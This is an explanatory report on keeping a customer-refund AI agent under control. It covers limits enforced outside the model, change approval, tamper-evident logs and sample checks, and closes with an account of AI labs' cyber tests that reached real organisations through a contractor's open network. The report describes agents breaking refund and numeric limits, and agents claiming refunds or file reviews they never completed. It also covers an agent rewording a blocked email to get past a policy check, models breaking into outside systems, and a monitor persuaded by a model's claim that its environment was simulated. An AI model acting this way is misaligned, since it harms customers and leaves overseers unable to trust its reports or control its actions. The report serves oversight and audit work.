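| Can the model ignore it? | Yes | No, if the call goes through the gateway | No |
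| Main weakness | Depends on the model's judgement | Misses calls that take another route | Often can't tell why the agent is paying, or for whom |

Surapani and colleagues describe a trade-off in where to place a check. A check close to the model has more information about the task but is easier to bypass, while one close to the destination is hard to bypass but has less information.

### Cutting the refund limit to €50

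To change the instructions, someone replaces "€200" with "€50" and looks for other places where the old figure appears, such as sample conversations or a policy document the agent consults. This is quick, and the next conversation uses the new text, but the model may not follow it. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a test in which a customer pressed for a refund to a different payment method. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke the rule against this, even though it was in the instructions. A check before the tool call enforced the rule.

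*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Stettler, Girardet and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment by the software company Skilder in which a user demanded a $1,200 refund when the limit was $500. With general instructions and only hints in the tool descriptions, agents paid a refund in 54 of 60 trials. When a specialist agent had the policy in its own instructions, it escalated the request without paying in 57 of 60 trials, or 54 in a variant with fewer specialists. However, no software would have stopped it from paying the full amount. With a ceiling enforced outside the model, no refund above $500 went out.

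That last result is weaker than it looks because only one attempt above $500 reached the ceiling, the authorisation layer was simulated, and Skilder sells the product. Even with the ceiling, agents paid an unrequested $500 in nine trials instead of escalating. The retailer should expect the same with a €60 kettle, where the agent may pay €50 and leave the customer short, or pay €50 and then €10. A limit on each call prevents neither, so the retailer also needs a rule on the total paid per order and a way to send larger claims to staff.

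The retailer adds a gateway rule that refuses refunds above €50. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a service in which security, compliance and operations teams can set such rules without modifying the agent's code. The rule must be exact. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the requirement as "$500 or less", but the sample rule beneath it permits only amounts below $500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500. Testing refunds of €50.00 and €50.01 would catch such an error. The retailer should also check that the rule is switched on and set to block. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a company gateway that limits spending on AI models. Its rules are active by default because a cap that someone forgot to enable does nothing. A separate setting in that gateway determines whether an active rule can block.

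An administrator lowers the limit for the agent's identity in the payment system. The lower limit also applies to anyone using a stolen credential for that identity and to any connector that bypasses the gateway. If the human refund team shares the agent's identity, it applies to them too. Refunds of €60 that are already queued may fail, so someone has to tell those customers.

The retailer should set the limit in the payment system or the gateway, preferably both, and then change the agent's instructions to match. The limit prevents the overpayment, and the new instructions stop the agent from promising customers €60 that it can't pay.

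Now suppose the limit sits in a connector, and only the integrator can release new versions of it. The retailer asks for a lower limit at six on Friday evening, and the new version goes live at ten on Monday morning. In those 64 hours the agent handles about 5,300 refunds. Each could be €150 above the intended limit, so the delay could cost up to €800,000, even if the contract entitles the retailer to the change. If the retailer can't set a limit anywhere else, its only other choice is to cut the agent off completely. Its staff would then have to handle all 5,300 refunds, including the small ones that the agent was handling well.

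### What common configurations can express

A company can only enforce limits that its systems can express. Surapani and colleagues compare three configurations, using published specifications and documentation rather than audits of live systems. Two are available today: tools connected through MCP with OAuth logins, and Amazon Bedrock Agents, a managed service for running agents. The third is an illustration in which one company's agent delegates work to another's.

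| What the company wants to express | MCP with OAuth | Amazon Bedrock Agents | Agents of two companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| On whose behalf the agent acts | Partly: the programs identify themselves, but the token doesn't carry the person | Mostly: each call traces to the agent's service role, but the person is missing | No: each side checks only its neighbour |
| What the agent may do | Mostly: the token lists permissions, but not the task | Partly: the role covers named actions, not a task | No shared format |
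| Less authority for a helper agent | No | No | No |
| A limit on what the agent may learn by combining sources | No | No | No |
| When permission ends | Mostly: by the clock, not when the task is over | Mostly: by the clock, not when the task is over | Withdrawal doesn't carry across |
| A check before each action | Mostly: of the token and its permissions, not of amounts or earlier steps | Mostly: of the action and the resource | Each side checks alone |

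Neither of the available configurations has an obvious place to set the €50 limit. With MCP and OAuth, the token can permit the agent to issue refunds, but the standard check doesn't cover the amount. Bedrock Agents checks which action the agent is requesting and on what resource. Surapani and colleagues conclude that the strongest arrangement today combines parts of both with a separate enforcement point that checks the values in a call and the steps before it.

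The lack of customer identity in the request also matters for refunds. A customer might ask the agent for a refund on someone else's order and get it. The payment system would approve the refund because the credential is valid and the amount, €40, is well under the limit. Lowering the limit further wouldn't help, because the problem is that the order belongs to someone else.

A gateway can close part of this gap. In *Understanding Cedar policies*, the refund rule also requires that the user be "John", and the gateway reads his name from his login token. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that the model can't alter what the token carries about the user, but does supply other values, such as the order quantity. The retailer could therefore put a customer number in the token when someone logs in to its web shop, and refuse refunds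 for anyone else's order. That doesn't work for a customer who writes by ordinary e-mail. AWS is describing its own product, but the distinction between values from a login and values from a model applies to any gateway.

### A trade that the model can't approve

Yu, Rabhi and colleagues (2026), in *A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software*, propose a general plan for dividing responsibilities between an agent and the systems around it. They built a prototype that checks investment trades against a fund's mandate, a set of limits on carbon intensity and on the size of any single holding. A portfolio manager asks the agent to check a trade and submit it, and the model chooses each next step. The rest is conventional software:

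1. A separate compliance service holds the mandate, and the request can't change it.
2. The agent's control program, not the model, gathers the figures for the check from earlier calculations.
3. When the agent submits the trade, the service checks it again and clears it if it complies.
4. If the trade breaches the mandate and the user asks for an exception, the service holds it until someone with the right to approve exceptions does so. That person can't be the one who submitted the trade.

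The researchers ran two trades through the service three times each. Each time, it cleared the compliant trade and held the one that breached two limits. They then tried to approve an exception for the held trade as different people. The service refused the portfolio manager, who had no right to approve exceptions. It also refused the person who submitted the trade, even when that person had the right, but it accepted approval from a compliance officer.

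The retailer could handle the refund for its €60 kettle the same way. The agent would submit the refund, a service on the payment side would hold it because it exceeds €50, and a supervisor would decide whether to approve it. Nothing the model wrote would change the limit.

This was a research prototype with no connection to a trading system. The researchers designed it around their own plan, and they acknowledge that their tests show its boundaries can hold, but not that they are better than other ways of dividing the work. They also point out that the boundaries protect a company only where the parts have separate credentials and privileges. If an integrator's administrator account controls both the agent and the compliance service, anyone using that account could change the mandate, and the rule about who approves exceptions would offer little protection.

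### Changes that don't look like changes of authority

The agent's effective authority can grow while its list of permissions stays the same, most clearly when it moves to a new model version. Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, tested eight models on simulated economic decisions. GPT-5.4 broke explicit numeric rules in 3.5% of its actions and GPT-5.4-mini in 22.3%. A retailer that switches to the smaller model to save money may get an agent that breaks its limits more often. A stronger model isn't automatically safer, since the more capable models in Cao and colleagues' tests generally overstepped more.

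Ling and colleagues also found that all eight models refused when a user directly asked an agent to exceed a limit on investment positions. But when the agent had a target for returns and no such request, two of the models exceeded the limit in 92% and 94% of their actions. Testing a limit only by asking an agent to break it can therefore be misleading. The retailer should test a new model on ordinary refund work under realistic targets, as well as by asking it for €100.

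The test also needs realistic session history. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) reports that a model's behaviour shifted when it took over another model's session history, in a way consistent with picking up that model's habits. The experiment doesn't prove that the habits caused the changes in performance. Even so, a new model that passes with an empty history may behave differently with six months of the old model's notes.

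Companies can miss a model update because it happens at the provider and nobody inside the company files a change request. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending the agent after such an update, testing it again and reinstating it only if it passes. That seems right when the provider changes the model without warning. If the company can stay on a fixed version, it can test the new one while the agent keeps running on the old one.

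Other changes come from the integrator or the retailer's own staff:

- Someone edits the instructions to say that the agent should settle complaints in its first reply. No limit has changed, but the agent has a new reason to pay.
- The integrator adds an e-mail tool. Together with the customer database, it gives the agent a way to send personal data outside the company. Surapani and colleagues recommend a fresh approval for new tools and for changed tool descriptions.
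- A new workflow sends refunds through a second program with its own credential, to which the €50 limit doesn't apply.
- The retailer raises the limit for the Christmas rush and forgets to lower it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) treats this as a failure in its own right, in which a grant stays available after its original conditions have changed. An expiry date on the higher limit would prevent it.

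### A procedure for changes

The procedure should cover all these changes, and no one person should propose, approve and release the same change. The integrator can help propose and test changes, but the retailer approves and releases them.

1. Propose. The retailer or the integrator writes down the old and new settings, every place where they appear, the reason and, for a temporary change, the end date.
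2. Test. Run last week's refunds through the new settings in a copy of the system and count how many outcomes change. Compare the old and new rules as well, because some edits do the opposite of what they seem to. In an AWS example, a rule blocks discounts on limited-edition products. Adding the condition that the order must also exceed 200 units looks stricter but permits more, since an order for 73 units now goes through. AWS's analysis tool flags the new rule as more permissive.
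3. Approve. The manager responsible for refunds decides, unless she made the proposal. A change that gives the agent more authority also needs approval from security or finance.
4. Release. An operations employee puts the change live with the retailer's own login, for a small share of refunds first if it increases the agent's authority. She then sends one test refund just below the limit and one just above it.
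5. Roll back if necessary. Keep the last approved instructions, rules, tool list and model version together, since restoring only one of them may create a combination that nobody has tested. Rolling back doesn't recover refunds already paid. If it would also raise a limit, it needs the same approval as any other increase.

In an emergency, one person on duty should be able to reduce the agent's authority without approval, but never to increase it. The quickest way is for her to switch on a rule, prepared in advance, that blocks refunds above €50. In Cedar, AWS's language for writing such rules, a prohibition overrides any permission, so she doesn't have to edit the existing rules under pressure. The manager reviews the decision the next working day, and the lower limit stays until someone approves a higher one. A small retailer can run this with two trained people, provided neither can approve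 her own proposal, but it needs cover when one is on holiday.

### Whether tight limits cancel the benefit

Limits create work for staff. If 30% of the agent's refunds are above €50, the lower limit sends 600 a day to staff. At five minutes each, that is 50 hours of work a day, and a retailer that kept the limit permanently would lose much of what it paid the integrator for. Requiring approval for everything would be worse. AWS warns of approval fatigue, in which people who face too many requests stop examining them.

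But a limit doesn't have to apply to everything. If only damaged-goods claims look suspicious, the retailer can hold those above €50 and keep the €200 limit for the rest. Checking each call adds little delay. Surapani and colleagues estimate that complex checks may take tens to hundreds of milliseconds. That would matter for an agent that makes hundreds of calls in quick succession, but not for one that issues a refund every 43 seconds.

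Some controls also help agents finish their work. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuide*, added a program that follows a customer-service conversation and directs the agent to the next step that company policy allows. On simulated airline, retail and telecom tasks, a GPT 5.4 agent's average score rose from 0.42 to 0.62, where a task counted only if the agent succeeded in all four attempts.

Stettler and colleagues' results are more mixed. They tested a rule that blocks a refund until the agent has offered the customer two alternatives. Among agents that had all their tools from the start, the rule cut premature refunds from 9 in 30 trials to none, and successful trials rose from 20 to 27. With Skilder's system, it cut premature refunds from 5 to none, but successful trials fell from 25 to 24 because some models didn't recover after the system refused them. A retailer is therefore likely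 to do better with a refusal that includes the next permitted step, such as passing the claim to a supervisor, than with an error message alone.

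## Verifying what the agent did

Limits and approvals reduce the number of wrong refunds, but the retailer still has to find the ones that got through and any refunds the agent promised but never made. For each case, the retailer needs to know what the agent did, on whose authority, which version of the agent was running, and what effect the action had.

| Question | Records that answer it | Example of a damaging gap |
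|---|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Every tool call with its details and the reply, including refused and repeated attempts | The log shows a call to the payment tool but not the amount |
| Under whose authority? | The agent's identity, the customer's request, the limit in force, and any approval with the approver's name and the time | The log names only an account that several programs share |
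| With which version? | The model version, instructions, tool list and code release at that moment | Only the current instructions survive |
| With what effect? | The payment ledger and the customer database | The only evidence is the agent's closing message |

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three results of checking a rule against a log: the agent complied, it broke the rule, or nobody can decide. If a supervisor must approve refunds above €50 and the log has no field for approvals, nobody can decide whether the agent complied, however much else the log contains. Logs also need to include failed attempts. In one of the paper's examples, a policy check blocks an agent's e-mail, and the agent rewords it and gets a person's approval on the second try. A log with only the final e-mail would not show that the agent might have worked around the check.

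### Why the agent's own account is weak evidence

Anthropic separates the transcript of an agent's work from the outcome. A flight-booking agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how often the two differ in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. On the retail tasks, agents failed in 895 of 4,029 conversations and claimed success in 47% of those failures, for instance by confirming a return that didn't exist. False claims of success therefore occurred in about one retail conversation in ten. On the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, agents claimed success in only 3% of failures, though one such set of tasks can't show that the checking caused the difference.

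Newer models still do this. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested agents running on twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, by having them review sets of files. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, its final answer either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. These rates don't carry over to refunds, because a long file review offers more chances to skip work than a single refund does. But the retailer can catch false claims the way the researchers did, by comparing the agent's answers with the recorded tool calls.

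Asking another AI model to read the conversations is a poor substitute for checking what the agent did. Advani tried five models as judges, and none scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, because they tended to rate conversations as successful when they ended in confident language. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83. Advani recommends using such classifiers to pick out conversations for closer checking.

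The integrator's dashboard may also rely on the agent's own claims. If it counts a case as resolved when the agent closes the conversation, the figure shows only what the agent claimed. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) observe in *Agent Flight Recorder* that common monitoring products assume that a single party both produces and reads the logs, and that the logs can be changed. Such logs are good enough for finding bugs, but not for settling a dispute in which that party may be at fault.

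Financial auditors follow a similar rule. Under *AS 1105*, a standard from the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of US-listed companies, evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company alone. The PCAOB (2025) has also added a paragraph on outside electronic information that the auditor receives through the company. The retailer is in the auditor's position, so its staff should download the payment records themselves rather than rely on a copy forwarded by the integrator they are checking.

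### One disputed refund

Suppose the retailer has cut the agent's limit to €50, and a service on the payment side holds anything larger for a supervisor. A customer complains that the agent promised her €60 for a broken kettle nine days ago and the money never came. An employee investigates:

1. Complaint. The customer forwards the agent's message, sent at 02:14 on 3 March, which says that it has refunded €60. This is good evidence of what the agent told her, but not of a payment.
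2. Payment record. The employee logs in to the payment company's site and finds no refund for her order. He also looks for €60 refunds to other customers that night, in case the money went to the wrong person.
3. Tool calls. In the trace, the agent requested the refund at 02:13, and the payment service replied that it was holding the request for approval. The agent then told the customer that it had paid.
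4. Authority. The customer had logged in to the web shop, and the order was hers. The approval queue contains the request, but no supervisor opened it before it lapsed a week later.
5. Version. The trace entry gives the model version and identifies the instructions as those of 20 February, which still set the limit at €200. An administrator had lowered the limit in the payment system on 1 March and forgotten the instructions.
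6. Effect. No money left the retailer's account, and the customer has a false confirmation.

The retailer pays her, corrects the instructions and makes someone responsible for the queue. It then searches for every other request since 1 March that the agent reported as paid but the payment service had held.

The employee needed all of these records. Without the queue's log, he couldn't tell whether a supervisor had refused the refund or never seen it. Without the payment service's reply in the trace, the integrator could claim that the service never reported the hold to the agent, and the retailer might be unable to disprove it.

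### Who holds the records

The retailer can get the payment record and the approval log without the integrator, but may need the integrator to get the trace. Whoever administers the trace store can usually alter entries, delete them or let them expire, and can withhold them during a fee dispute. A contractual right to audit helps only if the records still exist when the retailer audits.

The simplest protection is a second copy of the log. The agent's software can send each entry in real time to storage that the retailer administers, using a credential that can add entries but not change or delete them. Write-once storage, which blocks changes for a set period, also protects the log from the retailer's own staff. This matters because a customer has as much reason to doubt the retailer's records as the retailer has to doubt the integrator's.

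Nian and colleagues rank logs by how well they resist tampering: no protection, append-only, hash-chained and signed. A hash is a short code computed from data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different code. In a hash-chained log, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone changes a logged refund from €160 to €60, the hash stored in the next entry no longer matches. A person who controls the whole log could recompute all the later hashes, so someone else has to hold a recent one. The retailer could, for example, send its auditor the last hash of each day.

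Bindschaedler and colleagues built a recorder on this principle. In tests on artificial workloads, it detected every edit, deletion and reordering, and every attempt to show different histories to different people. It added about 48 microseconds per entry. The recorder also publishes hashes on a public blockchain, which the researchers consider justified when the parties to a dispute haven't agreed on a neutral third party. A retailer and its integrator can agree on one when they sign the contract, so they probably don't need a blockchain.

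These methods protect what is in the log, but they can't show that the log is complete or that entries written after an intruder has taken over the agent's host are true. The retailer therefore has to compare the traces with the payment ledger in both directions. A refund in the ledger with no trace is particularly worrying because it means something can pay customers by a route that nobody records.

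### Joining records from several firms

This comparison is easy if the agent's software attaches a number to each refund request and the payment company stores it. Without that number, staff would have to match refunds by time and amount. *ExecWeave* (2026), which presents a tool for linking agents' records across systems, treats matches without a shared identifier as weaker. With a refund every 43 seconds and clocks a minute apart, staff could easily confuse two refunds of €60. *Tracing the Messy Middle* (2026) reports that when the gateway has no record of a coding agent's request, this could mean either that the matching failed or that the agent bypassed the gateway.

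The problem grows with the number of firms. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, call for agent identities that every participant can check, a shared log in which tampering is detectable, and a signature from each firm on the records of its own agents. A signature proves that the firm vouched for the record, but not that the action happened. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever operates the orchestration layer responsible for keeping the records coherent across organisations. If the integrator runs that layer, the retailer depends on it for the combined record and has more reason to keep its own copies of the separate records.

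Surapani and colleagues included audit records in their comparison of three configurations. They rate tools connected through MCP with OAuth as partial, because the servers keep logs but a single party holds them. They rate Amazon Bedrock Agents higher, as substantial, because the platform manages the logging, but a single party still holds the logs. That party is not the integrator, provided that the integrator can't switch off logging in the retailer's account. They found no way to correlate the logs when agents from two companies work together.

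Surapani and colleagues conclude that "audit is per-component, not per-workflow". The retailer's database, payment system and mail service may each have a good log while nobody has a record of the whole refund. They also cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata, in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person in all their environments. Signed approvals would improve on that, but a signature shows only that someone used the supervisor's key, not that the supervisor understood what the agent would do.

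### Testing before acceptance

The retailer needs to estimate how often the agent is wrong before accepting it, and to check regularly afterwards. Investigating complaints isn't enough to measure this, because customers rarely complain about refunds they shouldn't have received.

An agent can handle the same request differently each time, so Mayer Brown recommends acceptance tests that measure performance statistically on an agreed set of cases. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating agents in drug development, finds that testing everything is generally infeasible and favours choosing cases by risk. For the refund agent, the cases could include an ordinary claim for a broken kettle, a claim for exactly €200, a claim on someone else's order, and a payment system that accepts a refund but fails to confirm it, which might lead the agent to pay twice. The retailer should keep some cases secret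 from the integrator, run each case several times and score the results in a copy of the payment system.

### What 300 clean checks prove

The retailer needs a random sample of real refunds to estimate the everyday error rate, because a test set full of difficult cases can't show it. Suppose staff draw 300 refunds from the payment ledger, check each against the order and the policy, and find no errors. If a share p of all refunds is wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones is (1 − p)^300, which is about 4.9% for p = 1%. An error rate of 1% or more would therefore produce such a clean sample less than one time in twenty, so the retailer can put the rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. Dividing three by the number of clean checks gives approximately the same limit.

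One percent of 2,000 is 20, so even with this good result, there could be up to 20 wrong refunds a day, worth at most €4,000. To lower the bound to two a day, staff would need about 3,000 checks with no errors. If they find one error in 300 checks, the bound rises to about 1.6%, or just over 30 a day.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Every refund had the same chance of selection. If staff sample only office hours, they miss whatever goes wrong at night. If they sample from the integrator's traces, they miss refunds that left no trace.
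- The reviewers notice every error. If they miss one in five, the same clean sample allows about 25 wrong refunds a day.
- The error rate stays the same after the sampling period. Even within that period the bound is an average. Over 30 days it allows 600 wrong refunds, which could all fall on one day.

A sample from the ledger also excludes refunds that the agent wrongly refused or, as with the kettle, promised but never made. To find those, staff need to sample conversations separately.

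The count of clean checks restarts when the agent's model changes, because the earlier checks measured the old model's error rate. If 200 clean checks came before the change and 100 after it, only the 100 apply to the new model, and its error rate could still be as high as about 3%, or 60 wrong refunds a day. The count also restarts when the agent gets new instructions or tools that could affect refunds.

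The retailer may not know that a change has happened. *Silent Updates* (2026) counts undisclosed changes to a provider's safety filters or routing as silent updates, even if the model stays the same, so the version name in a trace may not identify everything that ran. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a small manual trial in which database code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed all tests one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests that a silent change may have been the cause, although ordinary variation between runs could also explain a single failure. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) advises fixing the model version, logging it with every decision and replaying recorded cases after each update. Replaying them every week as well would give the retailer some chance of noticing an unannounced change.

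### Reviewers' time, storage and privacy

At five minutes each, 300 checks take 25 hours. Checking ten a day would take less than an hour and reach 300 in a month, but if the model changes every month, the retailer will barely finish checking one version before the next arrives. It would do better to check 50 a day for the first six days after a change and fewer after that. A program can compare all the agent's promises with the ledger every night, which leaves people to judge whether refunds were justified. Staff can also look at suspicious refunds, such as repeated claims from one address, but they have to keep these out of the random sample. To find out how many errors reviewers miss, a manager can slip in a few refunds she knows are wrong.

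Storing the traces costs little. Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder adds 512 bytes per entry, so six entries per refund would add about 6 megabytes a day, though the conversations take more space. The retailer should keep traces for at least any legal minimum period, and long enough to search them when an old fault is discovered, as AI laboratories have done with records of their cyber tests.

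Privacy is the harder problem, because the trace that settles the kettle dispute also contains personal data. Blanking out names and numbers before sending a trace to the integrator can make faults harder to diagnose and still leave the customer identifiable. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where the Evidence Lives*, using artificial data with deliberate faults, such as an agent fetching the wrong customer's records. With the full traces, a diagnostic program produced the correct output in all 210 faulty cases, 20 of which had needed no repair. After standard pattern-based redaction, it did so in only 140. A matching program could still identify the customer in 225 of 240 redacted traces, because encoded e-mail addresses and other remnants had survived.

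Giving each customer the same pseudonym throughout a trace worked much better. The diagnostic program again succeeded in all 210 cases, and the matching program identified nobody. However, the researchers had designed the pseudonyms for the same kinds of identifier that the matching program looked for, so real traces could leak more. Someone who already knew how many records each customer had could still identify 97 of the 240.

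The retailer should therefore send the integrator pseudonymised traces of the faulty cases only, and keep the originals. Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder can encrypt each entry with a separate key, so the retailer could open three entries for an investigator without exposing the rest.

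## Cyber tests that AI laboratories outsourced to Irregular

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google found out that their models had got into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. All four had used test environments built by Irregular, a Tel Aviv start-up that measures how well AI models can hack. The models were supposed to attack made-up companies on a closed network, but some of the test machines were connected to the internet.

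The laboratories supplied the models and Irregular supplied only the environment around them, which is different from how a retailer and its integrator divide the work. The laboratories were also about as expert as clients can be, so a lack of knowledge about AI doesn't explain what went wrong.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to get into a simulated system and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Before releasing a model, laboratories run these tests to learn what safeguards it needs, so they leave off the filters that block hacking in the released version. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that leaving them off is safe only if the model cannot get out of the test environment.

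Two other incidents from the same summer are easy to confuse with these. OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw and got into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access in its own tests, and some of the models went beyond the intended limits. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) counts the Hugging Face breach among Irregular's cases, but OpenAI (2026) describes it as separate.

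### Anthropic's search of its transcripts

Anthropic's posts give the fullest sequence of dates:

- January 2026: an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gets into outside systems during a test. Nobody notices.
- April: the earliest of three further incidents takes place, also unnoticed.
- 21 July: OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face breach.
- 23 July: Anthropic begins reviewing its own test transcripts, sees signs of internet access and stops all its cyber tests the same day.
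- 24 July: it identifies three incidents.
- 27 July: it notifies Irregular and the three organisations, though it can't reach one of them.
- 30 July: it publishes an account.
- August: it finds the January incident.
- 9 September: it publishes the fourth incident, having by then notified everyone affected.

The July review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have had internet access. The three incidents involved six of those runs, four of which affected the same organisation. In the most serious incident, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic reached two of the affected organisations in July, and neither had noticed anything.

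The review missed the January incident because its list of runs was incomplete. Anthropic had used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed those from a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found that set in August while assembling records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It contained one more incident, which brought the total to seven runs.

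Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar or worse severity, which gave Anthropic more reason to think it hadn't missed any. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* wrongly presents the wider search as necessary to find the incidents.

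Checking a sample would probably not have found the six runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company monitored some high-risk tests but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterward. A random sample of 300 of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 1.3% chance of including any of the six, and even a 10% sample, or about 14,000 runs, would have had only a 47% chance. Random checks are good for estimating how often common errors occur, but to find a rare event that could do serious harm, a company needs an automatic check on every run, such as an alarm for any connection to an outside address.

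A monitor also has to be given the right evidence. When Anthropic later tried one of its monitors on the transcript of the most worrying incident, involving Claude Mythos 5, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. In its recorded reasoning, the model repeatedly described the environment as simulated, and this persuaded the monitor, itself an AI model. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

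### How the other laboratories found out

Irregular notified the other three laboratories. OpenAI says it was notified on 29 July, two days after Anthropic had notified Irregular. Meta announced on 5 August that one of its models had got into an outside service. A Meta spokesperson said the company had learned of this from Irregular and would publish a full review once it had the facts, according to 凤凰网科技's *美AI三巨头翻车牵出这家以色列小公司，它是谁、做错了什么？* (2026), which summarises a CNBC report.

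Google confirmed on 18 September, after a report in the Wall Street Journal, that its Gemini model had got into three companies' systems in May. According to The Irish Times, Irregular told Google only at the end of July. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that an Irregular spokesperson gave the same timing for all the affected laboratories. The date comes mainly from Irregular, but it fits OpenAI's account, and Google's quoted statements don't contradict it. If the date is right, Google didn't know about the intrusions for two to three months.

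Irregular's account fits Anthropic's case less well. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told the laboratories in late July about incidents that happened in May. But Anthropic's incidents began in January, and Anthropic found them itself and told Irregular.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents disclosed | Four, the first in January | One | One | Three, in May |
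| Who alerted the laboratory | Its own staff | Irregular | Irregular | Irregular |
| When it knew | 23–24 July; August for the fourth | 29 July | By 5 August | Late July |
| Who stopped the tests | Anthropic | Irregular | Not stated | Not stated |
| Who told the organisations affected | Anthropic | Not stated | Not stated | Google says it ensured that they knew |
| When the public knew | 30 July and 9 September | 4 August | 5 August | 18 September |

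All four laboratories learned of the incidents because of events elsewhere. OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic's review, which led Anthropic to notify Irregular, and Irregular then notified OpenAI. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler similarly writes that in both the Anthropic and Hugging Face disclosures, the party that caused the incident held the main evidence but looked at it only after an outside event.

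### The four powers in these tests

Irregular controlled the network settings, and the laboratories seem to have relied on its description of them. Anthropic says neither firm knew about the open connection until its review in July. So the laboratories could not verify the most important setting and, as far as the published accounts show, could not change it themselves.

Anthropic had the transcripts, which is probably why it could find its incidents without Irregular's help. OpenAI's description of what its model did is based on Irregular's investigation. OpenAI may also have had transcripts, but it doesn't mention searching them.

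The laboratories were better placed to revoke access and interrupt a test. An agent can't take another step without its model, so a laboratory that hosts the model can stop a test by refusing further requests. Anthropic stopped its tests four days before it notified Irregular, which shows that it didn't need Irregular's cooperation. But as with Cloudflare and the stolen Drift token, the ability to cut off access didn't help until somebody knew there was a reason to use it. Anthropic's seven runs each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so someone watching the connections would have had hours to intervene.

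According to Anthropic's summary of the January incident, one model broke into outside systems after it couldn't abort its task. It might have stopped sooner if it had been able to. A refund agent that can't pass a case to staff could get stuck in a similar way.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that its engineers invented a company name for one test without realising that it matched a real internet domain. Models from several clients then targeted that domain. Each laboratory could see at most its own model's activity. Only Irregular had the information to notice that one real company was getting repeated visits, and it didn't notice. It points out that the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. A shared contractor can spread one mistake to many clients and may be the only party able to spot the pattern,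 so a client could reasonably ask whether anyone there is looking for it.

### An assumption that neither side checked

Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, but Irregular's machines did have access. Anthropic calls this a misunderstanding between the two firms. The prompts made the problem worse by giving the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. They also set no limits on where the models could look.

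A retailer could make the same mistake while testing its refund agent. Suppose the integrator says that payments in the trial are simulated, and the retailer puts this in the agent's instructions. If the payment tool is actually live, the agent may approve refunds freely because its instructions imply the money isn't real, and customers will receive them. The retailer can check by having the agent refund one cent and looking for it in the payment ledger. The equivalent check at Irregular would have been to try to reach an outside address from every test machine.

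Anthropic now advises its partners to write such limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than statements of fact ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction still applies if the network turns out to be open, which would make the statement of fact false, but neither wording replaces an enforced block.

The public accounts don't include the contracts or setup documents, so an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic failed to specify a closed network, Irregular failed to provide one, or each thought the other had checked. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* quotes Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, as saying on 3 November that the "isolation guards were not set up as they were intended". His statement puts the error in Irregular's setup, but he also spoke of a misunderstanding.

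The case also does not prove that outsourcing the environment caused the failure. The Hugging Face breach began in an isolated environment too, and no outside firm had left that one open. Anthropic's review of its recent internal tests found various configuration errors that models had used, though none led to a compromise of outside systems. The incidents are also weak evidence of how often business agents go wrong, because the laboratories had instructed these models to break into systems without the usual safeguards in place, and nobody gives a refund agent such a task. The parallel with a business agent is the relationship between the firms, in which each relied on a safeguard that neither had tested.

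### How each party described its responsibility

In its July account, Anthropic spread the blame across both firms, listing checks that each could have made, including validating the network before the tests and monitoring the logs during them. But it said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It also described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure.

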